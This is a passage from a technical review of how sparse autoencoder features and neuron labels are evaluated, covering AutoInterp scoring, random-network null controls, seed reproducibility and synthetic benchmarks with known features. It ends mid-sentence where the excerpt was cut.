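Scores probably vary widely between neurons, which the average doesn't show. If all 2,000 answers for the Sparse Transformer were independent and equally likely to be right, the interval would extend about 0.015 on each side of the score. The actual interval extends about three times as far, as one would expect if some descriptions work almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

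The choice of silent passages also affects how much a score of 0.866 means. If they are ordinary pieces of children's stories, few will resemble the neuron's pattern, and a rough description is enough to tell the two groups apart. "The end of a story" might do nearly as well for neuron 3125 as "a lesson learned". A harder test would include silent passages about lessons at school, or stories that end without a moral. The score should also be compared with baselines other than 0.5, because Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers often score about as well as SAEs trained on real ones.

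As a check by eye, Korznikov and colleagues made dashboards for 20 randomly chosen neurons, four from each layer, and found a specific concept for every one. Some of the labels are plain topics or words:

- planning verbs such as "discuss" and "brainstorm" (first layer)
- stones, minerals and crystals (second layer)
- throwing, as in "threw stones" (fourth layer)
- loud noises and bangs (fifth layer)

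Other neurons fire on a word in a particular construction. One in the second layer fires on "listen" when a character did not listen. Another in the fourth layer fires on "from" in phrases such as "tired from playing". These patterns would be hard to find by searching for single words, and they show that attention adds some context to a neuron's input before it reaches the MLP.

Twenty successes out of twenty is limited evidence that the model's neurons have clear meanings. A random sample this small could easily come out perfect even if one neuron in ten had no clear meaning. The people who designed the model also wrote the labels, and they did not have to predict anything from the labels.

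### What the strongest examples leave out

A description written from a unit's strongest activations may not fit its weaker ones. Near its peak of 0.31, neuron 3501 in the fourth layer fires on the colon or dash just before a surprise, as in "they saw something they had never seen before: a dead bird". Korznikov and colleagues base their label on this pattern. At half the peak, the four examples are all words rather than punctuation marks. Two are the article after "something strange", which is close to the label. The other two are "a" in a guess that a noise might be a lion, and "day" in a sentence about a coin found earlier that day. At a tenth of the peak, the neuron fires on "that", "It", "in" and "it", mostly in passages with no surprise.

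The neuron was active on 11,405 tokens, and twelve examples can't show what share of those tokens fit the label. But the examples do show that someone who looked only at the top row would have been too confident in the label. The students who examined neurons for Geva and colleagues in 2020 saw only the 25 strongest prefixes for each neuron, so they may also have been too confident in the patterns they found.

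The AutoInterp test reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Its active passages come from the whole range of activations, with a probability proportional to strength. To see the effect, imagine a neuron that fires at strength 1 on a tenth of its active tokens and at strength 0.1 on the rest. The strong activations then supply

$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 0.53$$

of the active test passages. Suppose the description fits only these, and the judge makes no other mistakes. It gets 53% of the active passages and all of the silent ones right, for a respectable score of 0.76. Yet when this neuron appears in a readout, its label is correct only one time in ten.

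Weighting samples by strength makes sense for describing what a neuron mostly contributes, because a neuron adds its value vector in proportion to its activation. The strong activations therefore account for 53% of what this neuron adds to the residual stream. But a description of what a typical readout entry means should count every activation equally. Readouts list strengths, so a reader can guard against the problem by comparing each strength with the neuron's peak. For example, an activation of 0.03 for neuron 3501 is weak evidence that anything surprising is about to appear.

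Detection also doesn't test whether a description identifies the exact token a unit fires on. When neuron 3501 fires on "a" rather than on the dash before it, the judge can still answer "active" because the passage contains "something strange". Position matters for a readout because each readout belongs to a single token. A unit can fire beside the relevant word, as Tamkin and colleagues found with the code for fighting that fired on "the" but not on "quarrel". Fuzzing or simulation would test whether a description gets the position right.

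### Labels from the value vector

A second kind of label describes a neuron's output rather than when it fires. It comes from comparing the neuron's value vector with the stored output vector of every token in the vocabulary and listing the best matches, which are the tokens the neuron directly promotes. The worst matches are the tokens it suppresses. Guide Labs labelled the discovered concepts of Steerling-8B from such lists.

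For neuron 3125, the best matches are "day", with a cosine similarity of 0.35, and "that", with 0.30, followed by "morning" and "night". From this list alone, one would label the neuron "times of day" rather than "moral lessons". In the stories, "learned a lesson" is often followed by "that day". The neuron responds to the first phrase and helps to predict the second, so both labels are correct but incomplete on their own.

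The text that activates a neuron can differ from the tokens it promotes, as expected in a model that learned only to predict the next token. A neuron in the fifth layer fires on "sure" in sentences like "From that day on, Lily made sure", and its value vector promotes "to" far more than any other token. Another, in the fourth layer, fires on "being" and promotes "angry", "jealous" and "naughty". Here the promoted tokens are more informative than the activating text, because "being" is a common word and the promoted tokens show which uses of it matter.

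Some pairs of labels are hard to reconcile. One neuron in the fifth layer fires on verbs in phrases such as "calmed down" and "fell down", but "down" is among the tokens it suppresses. Perhaps it corrects for other neurons that promote "down" too strongly. The dashboard shows each neuron separately, so it can't be used to test this explanation.

Output labels are least reliable in early layers. One first-layer neuron fires on "good" and "great", but its best-matching tokens include "hiding", "mad" and "bump", all with similarities below 0.18. Four more layers process whatever this neuron adds, so its direct effect on the prediction may be unimportant. Geva and colleagues had found the same contrast between lower and upper layers in their dense model. Every vector is closer to some tokens than to others, so the existence of a list of best-matching tokens is not evidence that the neuron promotes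 anything in particular.

The dashboards also compare each neuron's key vector with the input embeddings, but chance explains much of the similarity. For neuron 3125, the best matches are "Notes" at 0.28 and "revival" at 0.26. A random direction in 256 dimensions, compared with a few tens of thousands of others, would have a best match of roughly 0.25. The list for the "good" neuron is better, with "Good" at 0.33 and "Thank" at 0.31, although "South" comes between them. A first-layer neuron receives a vector that is still close to the token's embedding, but by the third layer attention and earlier MLPs have added so much that the embeddings are a poor guide to what a key vector detects.

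### Checking codes against a written rule

For simple patterns, a fixed rule can replace the language model as judge. Tamkin and colleagues did this for their codebook models with regular expressions, which specify patterns of characters. One code appeared to fire on years beginning with 2, so they wrote an expression that matches a 2 followed by three more digits. This let them compute precision, the share of the code's activations that match the pattern, and recall, the share of matches on which the code is active.

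Tamkin and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary neuron could do as well as a code. A neuron's activation varies in strength, so it needs a threshold above which it counts as active. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall, so a neuron can easily appear precise if only its few strongest activations are counted. They therefore set each neuron's threshold so that its recall equalled the code's, and then chose the neuron with the highest precision in the whole network. On average, the codes' precision was more than 30% higher than that of these neurons.

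The comparison favours the codes in one respect, because the researchers picked codes that looked interpretable, wrote rules to fit them, and then tested the neurons on those same rules. The exhaustive search over neurons partly makes up for this. (They write that it covered all 410 million neurons, but that is the model's number of parameters. With 24 layers and MLPs of the usual width, it has about 98,000 neurons.) The rules are also imperfect. The expression for countries misses some countries and spellings, so a code or neuron that correctly fires on a missing country loses precision.

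This experiment is good evidence that some patterns have their own code but no equally clean neuron. It can't show how many codes are interpretable, because the sample contained only codes that looked promising. The random sample of 100 neurons in the Sparse Transformer test is better suited to that question, though its judge is less exact than a regular expression.

### From balanced tests to real text

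Half the passages in the AutoInterp test are active, but in ordinary text the average neuron of the Sparse Transformer fires on only about one token in a thousand. An accuracy of 86.6% therefore has different implications for ordinary text than for the test.

Suppose the judge goes through a million tokens and is right 86.6% of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it is silent. The neuron fires on 1,000 tokens, and the judge flags 866 of them. It also wrongly flags 13.4% of the 999,000 silent tokens, or 133,866. The precision of its predictions is therefore

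$$\frac{866}{866 + 133{,}866} \approx 0.0064$$

On real text, fewer than one in 100 of the tokens the judge flags are real firings. In the balanced test, the same judge would have a precision of 86.6%. For half of its flags on real text to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 silent tokens.

This calculation makes three assumptions, and the result is sensitive to each of them.

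The first assumption is that the judge is equally accurate on active and silent text. The score is the average of the two accuracies, so 0.866 could also mean that the judge correctly labels every active case and 73.2% of the silent ones, which would put precision below 0.4%. Or the judge could correctly label 73.2% of the active cases and every silent one, for a precision of 100%. Because the average is compatible with almost any precision, it would help if researchers reported the two error rates separately.

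The calculation also treats accuracy on passages as accuracy on tokens. The neuron can fire on any token in a passage, so if each passage has 30 tokens and firings are independent, it fires in about 3% of passages. One flagged passage in six would then actually contain a firing, which is much better than one in 156 but still far below 86.6%.

Finally, it assumes that the silent text in the test was as hard to judge as silent text in general. The judge will make more false alarms in practice than in the test if the test examples were unusually easy, and fewer if they were near misses.

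Someone who reads a readout already knows that the neuron fired and only wants to know whether the label fits. Under the same assumptions, the judge recognises the described pattern in 86.6% of such cases, however rare the neuron is, so the low precision doesn't mean that labels in a readout are wrong 99% of the time. The low precision matters for inferences that start from the text. A story may contain what looks like a lesson learned when neuron 3125 doesn't fire, and a reader shouldn't conclude from the neuron's absence in the readout that the model has not registered the lesson.

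### When tests disagree: the ParityTransformer

Descriptions are one of several ways to assess units, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Mack and colleagues evaluated the larger ParityTransformer with Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs. They compared its built-in features with those of two SAEs trained on a dense model of similar loss. One was a standard TopK SAE, and the other was a Matryoshka SAE, which learns a small dictionary of broad features nested inside larger, more detailed dictionaries.

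The built-in features scored lowest on AutoInterp, with 0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891. They scored highest on sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a known property of a text from a few units. The lead was small, with 0.802 for the ParityTransformer, 0.786 for the TopK SAE and 0.769 for the Matryoshka SAE. The ParityTransformer had a clearer advantage in a test for feature absorption, where it showed almost none.

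*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes the problem for features that form a hierarchy. Every text about a dog is also about an animal, so an accurate dictionary might activate an "animal" unit and a "dog" unit together. But an SAE has to use few units at a time. It can use one fewer by building the animal direction into the "dog" unit and leaving the "animal" unit inactive whenever a dog appears. The "animal" unit then fires on cats, horses and birds but, for no apparent reason, not on dogs.

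An AutoInterp test can easily miss this gap. The active passages are text on which the unit fires, so they contain cats and horses, and the description "animals" fits them. The silent passages are mostly about things other than animals, so the judge would make a mistake only if one happened to be about a dog. A unit can therefore have a clear description and a high score but still systematically miss part of the concept in its label, which makes it an unreliable detector of that concept.

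This helps to explain how the ParityTransformer could lead on absorption but trail on AutoInterp. Its fixed, nearly perpendicular directions may also make absorption harder, since training can't turn the direction for "dog" towards the one for "animal". The Matryoshka SAE was a strong baseline, because Neuronpedia reports that this type does best on absorption among the seven kinds of SAE in its collection. But absorption scores are noisy. For SAEs at four layers of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* gives averages between 24% and 36%, each with a spread of about 20 percentage points or more. A result near zero stands out despite that spread, but smaller differences would not.

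The ParityTransformer's scores also depend on two additional training objectives that its designers used in the version they tested. They report that one improved sparse probing in pilot experiments and that the other improved AutoInterp, so they had partly tuned the model to the tests they later ran on it. Even with this tuning, its features were harder to describe than those of either SAE. The objectives also raised the loss slightly, from 2.808 to 2.842.

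## Comparison with random networks and random dictionaries

An AutoInterp score of 0.866 is well above the 0.5 that guessing produces, but guessing is an easy baseline to beat. A harder baseline is a network or dictionary with the same structure that has learned nothing. If it also scores well, a high score doesn't show that the real one has learned anything. Suppose 90% of dictionaries that capture a model's learned features would score above 0.85, and so would 80% of random dictionaries. A score above 0.85 would then multiply the odds that a dictionary captures learned features by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1.

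Researchers call a comparison with a random network or dictionary a null control. If the random one scores high on a test, the test is too weak to detect learning, but the trained one may still have learned something.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

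- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained input embeddings and output vectors left in place
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of every token's embedding, so that a word never has the same vector twice

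For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen units and then judged those descriptions in a fuzzing test. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores of the trained version and the three randomised versions overlapped. The noise version stayed near 0.5, so the method doesn't give high scores to everything. A network apparently needs no training to score well, as long as each word has a consistent vector.

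The fuzzing score was also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. Heap and colleagues trained a very small SAE, with four active units per token, on the model with one billion parameters. It reconstructed the activations much worse than their standard SAE, but its fuzzing scores were similar.

At 70 million parameters, however, the randomised models scored clearly lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The evidence at 70 million is less clear than the scores alone suggest, because the captions to that model's score curves emphasise how similar the versions are. Anthropic had also found a clear gap in a one-layer transformer in 2023. The Sparse Transformer has about 22 million weights outside its embeddings, so AutoInterp may be more informative for it than for a large model. But the size of the dictionary could matter more than the size of the model. The SAEs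 had 64 times as many units as the residual stream has dimensions, so larger models also got larger dictionaries. Heap and colleagues speculate that units in a larger dictionary are more specific and therefore easier to describe.

It may seem odd that a random network has describable units at all. One unit from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on the word "trainers", whether it refers to coaches at a tennis club, medical simulators or running shoes. The network has learned nothing about any of these, but it turns the same token into a similar vector each time, and an SAE can find that vector. A matrix of random weights doesn't destroy this structure. If the input is a sparse combination $z$ of the directions in a matrix $D$, then multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

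$$W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

which is the same sparse combination of different directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that a random MLP can make its input look sparser than it was. They leave open which of the two effects matters more in transformers.

### Token entropy

A unit that fires on "trainers" in every sense is easy to describe but shows little about what a model has learned. To detect such units, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a unit's activation is spread over different tokens. Let $p_t$ be the share of the unit's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. The token entropy is

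$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

It is 0 bits if all of the activation falls on one token and 2 bits if it is divided equally among four. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit.)

The Sparse Transformer's dashboards can illustrate the entropy of a neuron's top tokens, although four top examples are too few for a real measurement. The first-layer neuron for positive adjectives has one top activation on "good" and three on "great", so its entropy is about 0.8 bits. Neuron 3501, which fires before a surprise, is split about evenly between colons and dashes, so its entropy is about 1 bit. All four top activations of neuron 3125 are on "lesson", so its entropy is 0.

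Entropy did separate trained from random Pythia models. In the trained models, it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract patterns. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way.

High entropy is evidence of abstraction only when the unit also has a good description. The units of the noise version had the highest entropy, and nobody could describe them. In the randomised models, units that fired on many tokens tended to score poorly. Only the trained model also had units that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

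A unit with low entropy may do more than detect a token. The neuron for "from" in "tired from playing" would have an entropy near 0, yet it depends on the words before "from". A better check for such neurons would be the share of the token's occurrences on which they fire. This neuron should fire on only a few of the occurrences of "from" in the stories, while a plain detector would fire on nearly all of them.

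### SAEs with random parts

The other kind of null control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three such controls in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some weights fixed at random values. An SAE's encoder determines when each unit fires, and its decoder holds the direction that each unit adds to the reconstruction.

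- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change. The SAE learns only when to use them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can change during training, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate the units are random. The SAE learns only the thresholds for firing and the directions.

In their main comparison, these baselines score 0.87 on AutoInterp against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The causal editing test uses statements such as "Paris is in France". A researcher copies some of the SAE's values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language of Paris.

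The main figures come from different baselines, and none of the three baselines matches the trained SAE on every test. The table gives averages over three random seeds for SAEs with about 160 active units per token.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
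| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

AutoInterp and sparse probing scores depend only on when a unit fires. An SAE with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder still learns when each unit fires, so high scores are less surprising than they seem. They show that a unit can have a clear description even if its direction is arbitrary. The frozen encoder is the fairer control for descriptions, and its AutoInterp scores were lower, with only about 30% of units above 0.7. Its probing score of 0.638 was still well above chance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues explain this by noting that, among tens of thousands of units, some will match any given concept by luck.

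The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $r$ has the form

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any unit vector at right angles to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model, a feature the SAE needs will be almost at right angles to $r$, so $w$ can reach a similarity of about 0.6 to it. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The team calculates that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of lining up exactly with a given feature. That is correct, but a partial match may be all that the tests require.

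Their own results with tighter limits support this reading. Raising the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts the learned part of each direction from 0.6 to about 0.31 and lowers the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. When the same kind of random directions are fully frozen, the score is 0.562.

The editing score overstates what the frozen directions achieve, because it averages two rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. The fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above that level, and the frozen decoder in the table scores 0.054 above it, about a quarter as much. Causal editing therefore does distinguish learned directions from random ones in this layer, but in Llama 3 8B it does so only by a small margin. One SAE with a frozen decoder explained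 none of the variance in that model and performed at chance on probing, but still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. The other 19 may have been too noisy to detect a difference, since each used three seeds. The baselines still support the more limited conclusion that a high AutoInterp or probing score doesn't establish that a dictionary has the right directions.

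### Whether dictionaries repeat across random seeds

Random directions would also fail a test of agreement between seeds, because two SAEs with frozen decoders and different random seeds have unrelated directions. Even two soft-frozen directions that had learned the same feature as fully as the limit allows would have a similarity of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If fully trained SAEs find features that are really in the network, their directions should agree much more closely across seeds.

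SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds share some of their units. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the units of two SAEs to maximize their overall similarity. They counted a unit as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their units, while two for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary four times as large, shared 30%. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the units in the smaller dictionary appeared in only one SAE.

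Units that recurred had better descriptions on average, but some that didn't recur also scored well. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, although its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses some patterns that another would find.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found more agreement, with the average unit reappearing in about 75% of the other SAEs. They compared only the decoder directions, which is a looser criterion, and used a smaller dictionary. Most units recurred in nearly every SAE or in almost none. Removing some of the stable units harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

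The unstable units differed individually between seeds, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. A unit that doesn't recur may therefore reflect real structure in the network, even though its exact direction, and perhaps its label, depends on the seed.

Agreement between SAEs also develops later in training than good reconstruction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matched units rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was close to its final level from the start, and AutoInterp scores showed no steady trend. Similarly, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found that after 5% of training, most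 directions in one of their SAEs were still near their random starting points, but the SAE already explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end.

Measures of agreement need their own random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares each similarity score with the score of random dictionaries. In short training runs, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between dictionaries trained from different seeds was within 1.5% of the random level.

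Agreement between dictionaries can be high. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report an average correlation of 0.80 between the dictionaries of TopK SAEs after suitable design choices. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) improves consistency by solving for the best activations for each sample during training instead of relying on an encoder's estimate. But consistency alone wouldn't prove that the network had learned the features. SAEs trained on an untrained network might consistently find the direction for "trainers" because every run uses text containing that token.

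### What the controls mean for transparent networks

Transparent networks avoid one of these problems because the units in their readouts belong to the network itself and so can't be artefacts of a second network. Mack and colleagues make this argument for the ParityTransformer in reply to both sets of random controls.

The argument doesn't extend to the labels. A language model wrote and scored the labels for the Sparse Transformer's neurons in much the same way as for the SAEs with frozen parts. The Sparse Transformer scored 0.866, about the same as the random baselines' 0.87. The two tests used different models and texts, so the similarity means little in itself, but it shows that a score at this level needs a control.

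The controls that Korznikov and colleagues report are all trained dense models. Comparison with them shows that sparsity makes neurons easier to describe, but not how much of the score comes from learning. Measuring that would require an untrained Sparse Transformer with the same TopK rule, so that at most eight neurons per layer were still active on each token. A first-layer neuron with a random key vector would fire on whichever tokens matched it best, perhaps "dog", "purple" and "Tuesday", and a description listing those three words could predict its activity quite well. The untrained network might score close to 0.5 or close to 0.866, and the test would take little compute. The designers have also released checkpoints from every tenth of the training run, so other researchers could check whether the scores rise as the model learns.

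Until someone runs that control, some of the dashboards are better evidence of learning than the average score. A neuron that fires on "listen" when a character did not listen has to use information from earlier words consistently. An untrained network also mixes earlier words into each token's vector, but the mixture would pick out negation only by coincidence.

The designers do use one random control when they remove neurons. Zeroing 11 selected neurons cut the probability of "eat" to a fifth of its original value, while zeroing 11 random neurons left it at 0.998 of the original. This control is too weak because the random neurons were probably all inactive, and removing an inactive neuron changes nothing. The prompt has ten words, so at most about 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons can be active anywhere in it (slightly more if a word is split into several tokens). A random set of 11 therefore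 has only about a one-in-ten chance of containing even one active neuron. A fairer control would draw 11 random neurons from those that were active.

Training a transparent network such as a Sparse Transformer with a new seed produces a different network, and each readout could be correct for its own network, whereas two SAEs with different seeds give competing descriptions of the same network. All 35 models in the study share one seed, so it isn't known whether a second run would also produce a neuron for moral lessons. To find out, researchers would have to run both models on the same stories and look for neurons that fire on the same tokens. They couldn't compare value vectors directly, because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary and would differ between runs.

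### Does any nearly perpendicular basis work?

The ParityTransformer relies on the hypothesis that any set of nearly perpendicular directions can serve as its features. The frozen-decoder result supports part of this hypothesis because it shows that units can have clear descriptions even when training never adjusts their directions.

The frozen decoder's poor reconstruction is at most a weak objection to the hypothesis. That SAE had to reconstruct the activations of a finished network from directions unrelated to those the network had learned. In a ParityTransformer, the layers train with the fixed directions in place, so they can learn to write information along them and read it back. The frozen encoder is in some ways the closer comparison, since the ParityTransformer also uses fixed directions to determine which features are active. Most units with a frozen encoder had poor descriptions,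 while the ParityTransformer's features averaged 0.796. The difference suggests that training the network around the directions helps, although the two results come from different models and tests.

The same result weakens Mack and colleagues' evidence for their features. The ParityTransformer scored 0.016 higher on sparse probing than the better of two SAEs. In the experiments on Gemma 2 2B, a random decoder scored within 0.03 of a fully trained one, and the trained SAE's score varied by about 0.026 between seeds. A lead of 0.016 is therefore little reason to think that the ParityTransformer's features are better than an SAE's, or that its particular directions matter.

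The hypothesis also remains untested for other sets of nearly perpendicular directions, because all the models that Mack and colleagues evaluated used one family, built from an error-correcting code. They could test this by training otherwise identical models with several unrelated sets of nearly perpendicular directions, and one with directions that overlap strongly. If the hypothesis is correct, the models with nearly perpendicular directions should have similar scores. The model with overlapping directions would show whether being nearly perpendicular matters, or whether the limit on active features is enough.

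## Tests in which the true features are known

A comparison with random networks can show that a test is too weak, but not that a dictionary contains the right features. To check that, researchers need a case where they already know the true features. They don't know them for an ordinary language model, because training produces weights but no list of features, and the tools that could compile such a list are the ones that need checking.

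Researchers can obtain a known set of features in two ways. They can choose feature directions, generate artificial activations from them and check whether an SAE recovers those directions. They can also build a transparent network and use its units as the reference. The true features are certain with artificial data, but nobody knows how closely the data resembles the activations of a real model. A transparent network processes real text, but researchers still have to argue that its units are the true features.

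### Artificial data with 3,200 features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, who also built the SAEs with frozen random parts, drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions to serve as the true features. They then generated activation vectors of the form

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. On average, 20 features were present at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 units and a target of 20 active units, so its size and sparsity matched the data.

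The team tested TopK, Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of vectors instead of for each vector, so 20 is only the average number kept per vector. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each unit. All features were equally common in one version of the data, while in a more realistic version their frequencies ranged from about three in a million to 6%.

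| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, realistic frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three features that BatchTopK recovered at equal frequencies are those with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to some direction in the SAE. The three designs that failed at equal frequencies still explained about 67% of the variance. With realistic frequencies, all four designs explained about 71%. Someone who saw only the explained variance would have judged the SAEs reasonably good and, with realistic frequencies, could not have told the TopK SAE from the others.

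The team attributes TopK's success to its hard limit, which leaves training less room to find other solutions. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because BatchTopK also has a hard limit, though on the average number of active features per vector. BatchTopK also seems better suited to the data, since the number of features present varied from vector to vector, with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

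The team also calls TopK's advantage an artefact of the simplified data, because TopK SAEs with frozen random parts remained competitive with trained ones on Gemma 2 2B. But by the team's own argument, the scores in that comparison don't measure whether an SAE has found the right features, so similar scores can't show that the trained TopK SAE failed to find them.

### Why reconstruction can succeed without the right features

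With realistic frequencies, the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. The frequencies were spread evenly over 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common fraction $q$ of the features supplies a share of about

$$1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

of all occurrences. For $q = 0.08$ this is 55%. An SAE could therefore explain more than half of the variance with the most common 8% of the features and know nothing about the rest.

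By the same formula, if the 43% of features that the TopK SAE found are the most common ones, they account for 98.6% of all occurrences. On a typical vector with 20 features present, the TopK SAE would lack a direction for fewer than one of them on average, while an SAE with only the top 8% would lack nine. Even so, a researcher looking for a rare pattern would probably not find it with either SAE.

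Reconstruction is even less informative if sparsity isn't enforced. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested the older type of SAE, whose training only penalizes large activations. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with at most about eight present on average. In 200 training runs, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered the full set of features. In the best of the ten settings, only 3.6% of features had their own unit with a similarity of at least 0.95. Doubling the training time in one setting raised the median best similarity from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 runs with a faster training method also failed, although a third of them had too few units to succeed.

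The SAEs in the main runs had on average 75 to 123 active units, counting even tiny activations, in a space of only 64 dimensions. With that many vectors to combine, an SAE can reconstruct almost any point in the space, whichever directions it has learned. Good reconstruction is therefore evidence about the directions only if the SAE is limited to using a few of them at a time.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that very large activations in real models can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that captures this direction scores well almost regardless of what else it misses. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

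### SynthSAEBench: correlated and nested features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because the features in their artificial data occur independently. But their data may be harder than real activations in another way. It has one active feature for every five dimensions, while their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B typically use one active unit for every 14. Active features interfere with one another more when there are more of them per dimension.

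*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses less crowded but more structured data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 present at a time. Most features belong to trees, such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", in which a feature can occur only with the more general one above it. Features directly below the same parent exclude one another, so "dog" and "bird" never occur together. There are also weaker correlations across the whole set.

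No SAE recovered the features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each unit as a detector for its closest true feature and computed an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels reached 0.974, so the vectors contained enough information to detect the features more accurately than the SAEs did. One reason for the gap is that the SAEs had only 4,096 units, which makes them more likely to mix several features in one unit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect a real model to have more features than any SAE has units.

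Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the Matching Pursuit SAE was the best design for reconstruction but among the worst for finding features. It selects its units one at a time and subtracts each contribution before choosing the next. When they packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the other designs explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, even though its units matched the true features less well, apparently because it used accidental overlaps between features to improve its reconstruction.

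It is less clear which design recovers features best. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and measured how close each true feature was, on average, to the nearest direction in the SAE. TopK did best, scoring 0.644 or 0.825 depending on the number of active units. Matryoshka, which had the best score in the original study, came last with 0.309 and 0.375. The original study didn't include TopK, and it scored the SAE's units rather than the true features, so an SAE that represents only a few features well could score high in that study and low in the rerun. But the rerun shows that TopK's advantage isn't confined to data with independent features, which is another reason to doubt that the advantage is just an artefact.

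Researchers can also use artificial data to check the metrics that evaluate SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin examined how well the metrics in SAEBench agree with the known answer. Chanin used 35 SAEs trained on artificial data, three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one built from the true features. Two of the metrics, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed several checks, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using them to evaluate SAEs.

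Every feature in this data is a fixed direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that this may not hold for all concepts in a real model, and that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated. They therefore describe the benchmark as a lower bound, because a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model, but one that succeeds may still fail there.

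### Real neurons as the answer

In the Sparse Transformer, each MLP output is a sum of at most eight value vectors, which can be read from the weights. An SAE assumes this structure, but here it arose from training on text. Korznikov and colleagues used the model to compare an SAE with a transcoder. The SAE reconstructed the output of the third layer's MLP, and the transcoder predicted that output from the MLP's input. Like the MLP, both had 8,192 units and kept eight active.

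To score the results, Korznikov and colleagues used mean-max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each true vector, it takes the similarity to the closest learned vector, and it then averages these values:

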